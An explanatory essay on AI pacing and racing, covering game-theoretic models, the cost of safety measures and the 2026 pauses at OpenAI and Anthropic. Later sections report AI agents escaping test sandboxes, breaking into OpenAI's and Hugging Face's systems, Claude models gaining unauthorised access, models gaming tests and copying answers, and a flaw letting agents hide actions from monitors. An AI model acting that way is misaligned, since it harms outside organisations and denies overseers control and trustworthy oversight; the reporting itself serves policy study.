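The cap slows development just enough to keep the leader's monthly risk below a ceiling. The rule about older models makes AI researchers use a model from some months earlier, so they lose part of the speedup from newer AI. Without a foreign rival, the cap lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. But when a rival is racing behind, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Measured against a 12-month mutual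 pause, the cap has a delivered share of about −32%.

A cap on monthly risk and a pause at the start have different effects because they slow the leader at different times. In the scenario, three quarters of the danger in a full-speed run comes in the last three months, when AI is most capable. The cap hardly affects the early months but lengthens the final ones. The leader then spends a long time with very powerful AI while the follower, whose safety research is only half as productive, catches up, leaving the world with two highly dangerous projects instead of one. A pause at the start delays the leader while its AI is still relatively weak. When the leader restarts, it passes through the dangerous period quickly and with more safety knowledge.

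Slowing down too much can also backfire. When the leader cuts research from 5% to 0.85%, the risk from its own AI falls by 7 percentage points, but the risk from the follower's AI more than doubles. A shared rule that binds only one country's companies may be dangerous for the same reason. The 0.06% research share that is best for three competing companies would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 14 months.

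The last column of the table partly reverses this ranking. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the slowest leader produces the lowest risk, 67%. A slow leader also slows the follower, which gives the follower more time to build its own safety knowledge. A government choosing how to slow down would therefore need to know whether the first country to finish could protect everyone from the second, which nobody can know in advance.

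### When racing stops being worthwhile

Gan's models usually assume that one side restrains itself. In their September preprint, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead ask when a company that cares only about profit would choose to slow down. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a complete halt to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company's full speed. AI is harmless as long as the most capable system stays within the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk may grow the further the system exceeds the level.

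The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the profit from it. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and $g$ the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single effective hazard, which falls into one of three regions:

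- **Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the companies race.** If both race instead of keeping pace with safety research, both earn more, and the extra growth outweighs the danger. Even a company whose rival promised to go slowly would race.
- **Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may either race or pace.** Both would prefer to go slowly together, but a company that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.
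- **Above $(1-g)\alpha$, it is no longer an equilibrium for both always to race.** The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, which put the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, just inside the middle region. A leader whose AI is exactly at the limit of what safety research can handle considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing after that, it races too, because racing brings a payoff of 0.3448, which is 1.5% more than the 0.3396 from slowing down. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, the leader slows down first.

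In the equilibrium with pacing, a company that is behind always races. The leader may advance beyond the safe level and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader chooses this pause out of self-interest, though opponents of the analogy consider such one-sided restraint unlikely.

However, a leader already far beyond the safe level keeps racing, because a pause would leave its existing AI dangerous for a long time and sacrifice too much growth. Higher hazard, faster safety research and more patience all make pacing more likely. But even if safety research advanced at almost full speed, racing could remain an equilibrium.

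Two assumptions make restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's model of three companies. First, only the most capable AI creates danger, so when the leader stops, its follower adds no risk until it catches up, and the delivered share is 1 until then. In Gan's model, every company adds danger of its own. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the most capable system can do the most harm, but a careless company with a slightly weaker system can still do a lot. Second, no company wins or loses permanently. A leader that is overtaken earns less but can continue, so its advantage is worth much less than a decisive military lead would be.

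Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can race for months before its rival notices. If safety research runs at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a company racing in secret gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle region, pacing may then be possible only if the delay is short enough. Whatever the delay, pacing is impossible below that region and possible above it.

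### Whether higher stakes deter anyone

Tan (2026), in the May draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the first competitor to deploy AI with general human abilities takes almost everything, and that a catastrophe would hit both competitors equally. Tan argues that the harm from a catastrophe then cancels out of the decision, so the prospect of a bigger one would not deter either side.

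Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% risk of catastrophe whichever side deploys first, and that a catastrophe would do $D$ of harm to each side. If there is no catastrophe, the side that deployed first gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is then worth $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3D$, and letting the rival go first is worth $-0.3D$, so deploying first is better by 70 however large $D$ is. In the terms of the inequality, Tan assumes a delivered share of zero, so increasing the benefit still leaves the product of the two at zero.

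The result is fragile, because the deterrent would return if waiting made things slightly safer. If waiting lowered the risk from 30% to 25%, a company would prefer to wait whenever the harm from a catastrophe, $D$, was above 1,400. That is 14 times the prize, but a catastrophe that killed everyone could easily be that bad for a government. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon produces stable cooperation when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes competitors who have not started racing, whereas in his the rival is already speeding up.

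Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about whether one side's delay makes the eventual AI safer. A rival that is a few weeks behind and equally careless would probably deploy much the same system whether or not the leader waited, as Tan assumes. If the rival is a year behind and learns mostly from the leader, a pause gives safety researchers extra months.

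## How much ground each AI safety measure gives up

The objection's second premise is that AI safety requires restraint. The models of how rivals respond mostly describe a leader that slows down sharply or stops, but proposed safety measures range from publishing a document to halting all training. The table orders these measures by how much they would delay a company that now uses about two thirds of its computing power for research. The delay is how far behind the company would be after a year, compared with where it would have been without the measure.

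| Measure | What the company gives up | Delay after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety policies and tests for dangerous capabilities | Staff time and a little money | 2–4 days |
| Outside audits and checks on where chips are | About as much again | Another 2–4 days |
| 5% of computing power for safety research | A small part of its other research | 2 weeks |
| 25% of computing power for safety research | More than a third of its other research | 2.5 months |
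| Ban on using the newest models for AI research | The extra speed that the latest AI provides | 1 month at first, perhaps 6 later |
| 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | Nearly all its other research | 7–9 months |
| Full pause | All progress on capabilities | 12 months |

These are rough calculations. They assume, as Gan's models do, that a company needs four times as much research computing power to go twice as fast. If the share of computing power in research falls from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the delay after a year is

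$$12\left(1-\sqrt{s_1/s_0}\right)$$

months. The starting share comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If 25 points of this go to safety research, 41 remain, and the delay is 2.5 months. Some of the 66% already pays for safety research, so the calculation slightly overstates the loss.

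A delay may shorten the American lead by less than the delay's own length. Chinese language models have lagged behind American ones by seven months on average, according to TIME. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the gap at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted. At that rate, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by about half a month, as in Gan's two-country model. A year's pause would use up most or all of the lead, while the first two measures together would use up at most about 4% of it.

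### The price of tests and audits

The estimate for the first two rows starts from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late-2025 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He says these require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

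Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, since companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25–75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff time and delay, and suggested 1% in total. He understood that safety advocates would next ask for outside audits and a way to verify the location of advanced chips, which might add another 1%. He put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which a 2% rise in training costs would reduce to about 9.8 to one.

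Alexander's training cost looks far too high for a single model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run cost $500 million, $25 million would be 5% of it. But a company's speed depends on all its research, and final training runs are a small part of that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and hardware, estimates that these runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

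The estimate of a thousandth is about right when compared with a whole year's research. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and roughly half of its computing power went to research in 2025. If the split is the same this year, $25 million is 0.1% of OpenAI's research computing. It is about 0.2% of Anthropic's at the early 2026 rate, and probably less now, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's total computing spending reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Multiplying by ten for staff time and delay, as Alexander did, gives 1–2%, and doubling that for audits and location checks gives 2–4%.

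His ten-to-one figure for the advantage may also be a little high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to one. A 2% rise in costs would lower it to 7.1, and a 4% rise to 6.9. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a company growing at that rate would make up even the 4% loss in about sixteen days.

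Other policies affect the ratio much more. Alexander cited projections for 2026 in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government lets American companies sell China advanced chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Without those chips, the American advantage would be about 50 percent larger.

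This comparison also suggests that location checks might gain the United States at least as much ground as they give up. If they had stopped a tenth of the smuggling, China would have about 3% less computing power, which would roughly offset the cost of all the tests and audits. Stricter security at AI companies would also make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models. Alexander concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI safety regulation would slow the United States relative to China or speed it up.

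### Friction inside a company

Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's premises but not the conclusion. He argues that no organisation can keep safety testing separate from the rest of its work, and that compliance creates "coordination friction", which slows people down as they try something, learn from it and try again. By his count, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He accepts that the lawyers may still be worth having because of the trouble they prevent.

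Krishnan also expects the burden to grow. Financial regulation expanded after the 2008 crisis and aviation security after the attacks of September 2001, and in his view such rules rarely shrink. Alexander thinks small rules now could prevent larger ones later, because governments overreact after a disaster.

In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander replied that he had already counted the friction. The tests themselves cost a thousandth, and he had multiplied that by ten, to 1%, to cover complexity, staff and delay, so adding friction again would double-count it. Krishnan answered that he saw friction as a structural limit on an organisation's speed, while Alexander was treating it as a tax. A company can offset a 1% tax by buying 1% more chips, but it can't spend money to avoid waiting for a decision.

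Neither of them had measured anything. Alexander relied on the opinions of unnamed employees, and the Facebook example shows that a department can be a nuisance, but not how much of one. If compliance slowed American research by 10%, the United States would fall about five weeks behind per year. That is several times what Alexander's figures imply, and over three years it could use up half of a seven-month lead. Compliance would have to slow research by 58% to use up the whole lead in one year, even if China's progress did not slow at all.

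Current practice gives Alexander some support. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their most capable models. These companies kept improving their models quickly. But most of the plans are voluntary, and a company is unlikely to volunteer for something that slows it down much. A legal duty backed by fines could cause more delay.

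Tests also delay a company far more when they find something. Suppose each year there is a one in five chance that a test reveals a serious danger and the company holds back its next model for three months. The expected delay is then 18 days a year, several times the delay from running the tests. A government can't avoid this delay and keep the benefit of testing, because finding a danger protects nobody unless the company acts on it. So even the measures that give up the least ground require some restraint, though only if the danger is real.

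Tests may also miss dangerous capabilities before companies release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Rules that would slow American companies

The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States go far beyond tests and audits. They start with a temporary pause, then move to either fixed shares of computing power or a ban on using new models for research, and eventually to a cap on risk. The project published them in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and describes them as tentative.

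Under fixed shares, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since otherwise they could get other firms to do part of their research.

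Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than any official which it is mainly doing. Requiring companies to publish their code and results solves this problem for the regulator, because a company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all of the research and then give the results to its competitors. The drawback is that companies may protect their best methods by keeping them out of safety experiments, which makes the experiments less relevant. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

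These two minimums leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. The group assumes the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the table gives a range. A company that cuts this share from 66% to 5% falls almost nine months behind in a year, and one that effectively has 10% falls just over seven months behind.

Very little of this sacrifice is money, which makes the rule a nearly pure example of giving up advantage to compare with asteroid defence. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and according to its stock-market filing, demand exceeded the computing power available. Raising the share to 70% would give it more than two and a half times as much computing power to sell. An American AI company could therefore become more profitable under the rule, at least until foreign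 companies offered better models, even as the country gave up most of its technological lead.

The alternative is to let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. How much progress a company loses depends on how much the newest models help. If they speed up research by 20% and the older ones speed it up by 10%, the company loses about a month of progress per year. If the newest models make research four times as fast and the older ones twice as fast, it loses six months per year. AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt that AI research is about to accelerate will accept the rule, since they would expect it to do little harm. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

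But a Chinese company seven months behind would then have slightly better tools than its American competitors. Its newest model would match an American one from seven months ago, while the Americans would have to use nine-month-old models. The Chinese company's advantage in tools would grow as the gap closed. This helps explain why a similar rule raised the global risk in Gan's model when a foreign rival kept racing.

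### A cap on monthly risk

In principle, AI Futures Project would prefer to limit how much existential risk each company may cause per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for the period ahead, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. With fixed shares of computing power, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when AI is more dangerous but can also help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward a company for making its models safer in ways other than slowing down, such as by using a less efficient design that humans can monitor more easily.

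The group illustrates the cap with the example from which Gan took the 75% risk. In that example, AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if companies go at full speed for 18 months. With the cap, the United States could reduce this to about 40% "while staying ahead of China". The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies.

If three companies each cause a 1% risk per month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, which is less time than the full-speed run takes. If the monthly cap extended the dangerous period to 30 months, the total would reach 60%, and each company would have to average about 0.6% per month to keep it at 40%. AI Futures Project calls a 1% limit enormously high compared with aviation safety, but also thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to meet.

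The cap removes 35 of the 75 percentage points of risk, which is 47% of full protection if full protection means no risk at all. The group thinks the United States can slow down for at most a year or so before China catches up, whereas an international agreement could allow a slowdown of years or even decades. The estimate also depends on the assessors, who might be wrong and would face pressure from companies for favourable results. A government could also use the cap to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of computing power.

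### What China would do

AI Futures Project gives several reasons why the United States should slow its own companies before China agrees to do the same. China might follow because it also wants AI development to go safely. If it didn't, the experience could still help the two countries reach an agreement later. Slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. The risk limit would become stricter if China introduced similar rules and looser if it accelerated.

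The group also argues that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. If the United States slowed down and used the time to improve security, it could have a larger lead when AI became most dangerous. A government that believes this might conclude that slowing down gives up no advantage.

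Whether China would follow voluntarily is speculative, and the group says only that it might. Speeding up again would protect the lead but reduce safety, because the United States would return to racing just when both countries were close to very powerful AI. It would also have to know how far China had got. A cap that stayed in place too long could raise the global risk, as it did in Gan's model. Relaxing the cap in time could avoid this, but would lose much of the safety the cap was meant to provide.

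The group's members disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now. They agree that it should begin once companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They also agree on testing milder versions now, particularly a safety share of 5–20%.

### Modest measures or more time

Alexander and AI Futures Project are discussing different policies. Alexander believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but his 2% estimate covers only the tests, audits and location checks that safety advocates were asking the United States to adopt alone in 2025. It does not cover stopping AI development. He points out that even Pause AI, the most extreme organisation he could find, mainly wants a pause by a treaty that includes China. He accepts that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially.

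The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also prefers to start with modest measures, and looks for policies that the country won't regret if the danger turns out to be small. It proposes 23 measures, including disclosure rules, a larger government testing centre, tighter chip controls and research on ways to verify agreements. One of its criteria is that a measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. A measure that gave up much of the American lead would fail this test, so the list is little help in judging whether measures that give up less are enough.

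If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the institute would go further and encourage companies to move computing power and researchers into safety work and practical applications. It thinks AI could still improve much faster than today under this kind of pacing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the institute's shorter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They also warn that technology for verifying limits on AI development is immature, and that without it pacing could turn into a pause.

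AI Futures Project wants time to make very powerful AI safe, which tests can't provide. A test can show in March that a model is trying to deceive its developers, but if the model's successor arrives in April, the result may not help much. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies this as the group's main disagreement with *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower progress. If progress is that slow, developers and governments will have time to respond to each warning, and months of deliberate delay would give up a great deal for little extra safety. If AI Futures Project is right, tests and audits are still worth having but won't be enough.

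Measures that give up little lead could remove more risk per day of lead lost and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose the risk is 75%, and tests and audits would remove 7 percentage points by giving up a week's lead, while a strict slowdown would remove 35 points by giving up six months. Each point removed would take about one day of lead with the tests and audits and about five with the slowdown. A sensible government would adopt the tests first, but would then have to decide whether removing another 28 points was worth giving up nearly six more months. The objection's second premise is right about the slowdown but wrong about the tests, which require almost no restraint.

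Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that pacing has to apply to the whole industry. A company can accept the measures in the top rows of the table alone without losing much to its competitors, but it wants a common rule for those in the bottom rows.

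The evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating doesn't yet settle which side is right. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show capabilities growing faster since the company's Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The institute adds that even full automation of AI research might only keep progress at its current rate. In that case, the measures that give up the most ground would be much less necessary, and the ban on using new models for research would also give up much less ground.

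## What AI companies gave up on their own in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched each level of dangerous capability in a model with a set of safeguards. The company originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It withdrew this promise on 24 February 2026.

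Anthropic's reason closely resembles the objection's third premise. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on several developers. If one pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that the world could end up less safe, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

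Anthropic's claim goes further than Gan's model of three companies, in which one company's near-halt still lowers the risk. A pause would make the world less safe only if the delivered share were negative. That could happen if rivals sped up, or if they depended on safety research that the paused company would otherwise have done. Gan's model can't rule out the second possibility because its companies learn nothing from each other. Anthropic has not estimated either effect.

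Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the case the objection describes. Like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, Anthropic offers to use up a lead but not to fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

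GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new policy that it introduced these protections alone and "at reasonable costs". It doubts that it could do the same at higher levels of protection, and cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore kept the protections it could afford and dropped a commitment that might have weakened its competitive position, before it ever had to carry that commitment out.

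Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its commitments. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the pledge as depending on other companies, and argued that the company could easily have written such a condition into the policy. A company hasn't yet given anything up if it can rewrite a promise before keeping it would require a sacrifice. The activities that AI companies stopped later in the year are better evidence of what they gave up.

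### The pauses

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations scientific panel found that no human directed the individual steps, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

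Both companies stopped some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, until each met new security rules |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
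| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI paused this training partly because of the attack and partly because it had decided on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also explains that the company put the largest run on hold so it could first train and test smaller models and get more evidence that they behaved as intended. OpenAI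 restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The new safeguards lasted about a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out of a secure test environment again on the weekend of 19–20 September. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). This time OpenAI paused more of its work, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI said training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune). OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

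In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### How much ground OpenAI lost

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Some research continued throughout, but even if all of it had stopped, the pauses would have set OpenAI back by less than a month. This estimate excludes the hold on the largest run and the restrictions that began in July. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the delays.

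Investigating the attack cost OpenAI very little money. Experts estimated that it spent $4–15 million on computing for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion a year to computing, so $15 million is less than three hours of that spending.

Monitoring may set the company back more than the pauses did. OpenAI now runs automated checks on its most capable models whenever they use tools in training and evaluation, and it estimates that these checks use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. Under the square-root rule used earlier for safety measures, the delay after one year would be about a month if all of its research carried this burden, or about 17 days if half did. Unlike the pauses, this burden continues for as long as the monitoring does.

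Customers had little reason to notice the August pause, because OpenAI kept working on its commercial products and released its new flagship model on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. The cancelled October release affected customers more directly. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good as the model it replaced, they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improvement.

By then OpenAI was claiming to be ahead of its closest rival. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, which put the new model 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI also charged 20% less for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra. Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. Still, if OpenAI had fallen far behind, it would have struggled to produce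 this result less than seven weeks after it resumed training.

The pauses may still have set the companies back. Nobody knows how good GPT-6.2 Astra would have been without them. Anthropic was holding back some of its own work during part of the same period, so comparing it with OpenAI may hide a loss both suffered relative to other companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Revenue is also a poor measure of the loss, because the companies kept selling while they paused training. Any damage to revenue would mostly come later, when customers compare the next models.

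### Amodei's three steps

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown much longer than these pauses. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had asked for less in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he supported mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, and thought that more aggressive measures might become necessary later.

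He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the agents at OpenAI had carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make AI behave as intended.

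Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

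Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made slowing down conditional on agreement with other companies or governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The one commitment Anthropic made alone therefore required little sacrifice and was quickly matched, like much of the restraint that countries have shown.

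A company could still lose some of its advantage if evaluators carried its secrets to rivals. OpenAI guarded against this in a trial that began before Amodei's essay. From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

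This secrecy limits how much evaluators can help with pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay in seeing a rival's progress makes restraint harder. Evaluators could shorten that delay, but only if they were free to tell rivals how fast a company was moving. They also have no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies an outsider can only "ask, warn or publish".

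Employees have also asked the American government for help. Their open letter about tools for pacing, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has over 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. They appeal to the government because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own pace but "none can slow the others".

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue. He suggested that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would mostly cost them money, since they would lose sales but could still use the models for research. It would also leave much of the danger in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never released the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

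### Keeping a lead over China

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic had argued in May, in *2028* (2026), that whichever political system builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese government would use a lead for repression and military power. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and an end to large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. It thinks democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with both measures.

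Anthropic also says this lead is good for safety, because a close race discourages companies and governments from taking precautions. A long lead would also provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If China kept advancing at its present speed, taking that time would shorten the lead by the same amount. The AI Futures Project estimates that a halt of about a year would exhaust the present American lead, so American companies would need either a longer lead or China's cooperation to slow down for as long as Amodei suggests without being overtaken.

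The two parts of this plan, a request for restraint and a demand for tighter chip controls, may undermine each other. A government that hears both can easily conclude that the purpose is to keep it behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

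Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. If he is right, a country that slows down gives up less than Amodei fears, at least until AI becomes so powerful that the lead also endangers the country that holds it.

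President Donald Trump refused to slow down. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported that at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, on the same day he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and audits. His refusal makes the second of Amodei's steps much harder, because companies that agree among themselves to limit their progress may need the government's permission. The country best placed to give up advantage for AI safety has, for now, declined to do so.

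### Sacrifice or repair

One could read the pauses as a competitive sacrifice for everybody's safety. No law required OpenAI to stop training, and it did not wait for its rivals to stop. It shelved a model it could have sold and delayed its largest training run when investors were paying for speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. If a tenth of that fell due in one year, Anthropic would owe about $1 billion a week, whether or not it was training anything.

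But both companies paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents attack strangers risks lawsuits, regulation and losing customers. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also had a defective product to fix, since a model that has learned to cheat in training is less useful to customers. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, including one agent that copied the answer to a task it was supposed to work out.

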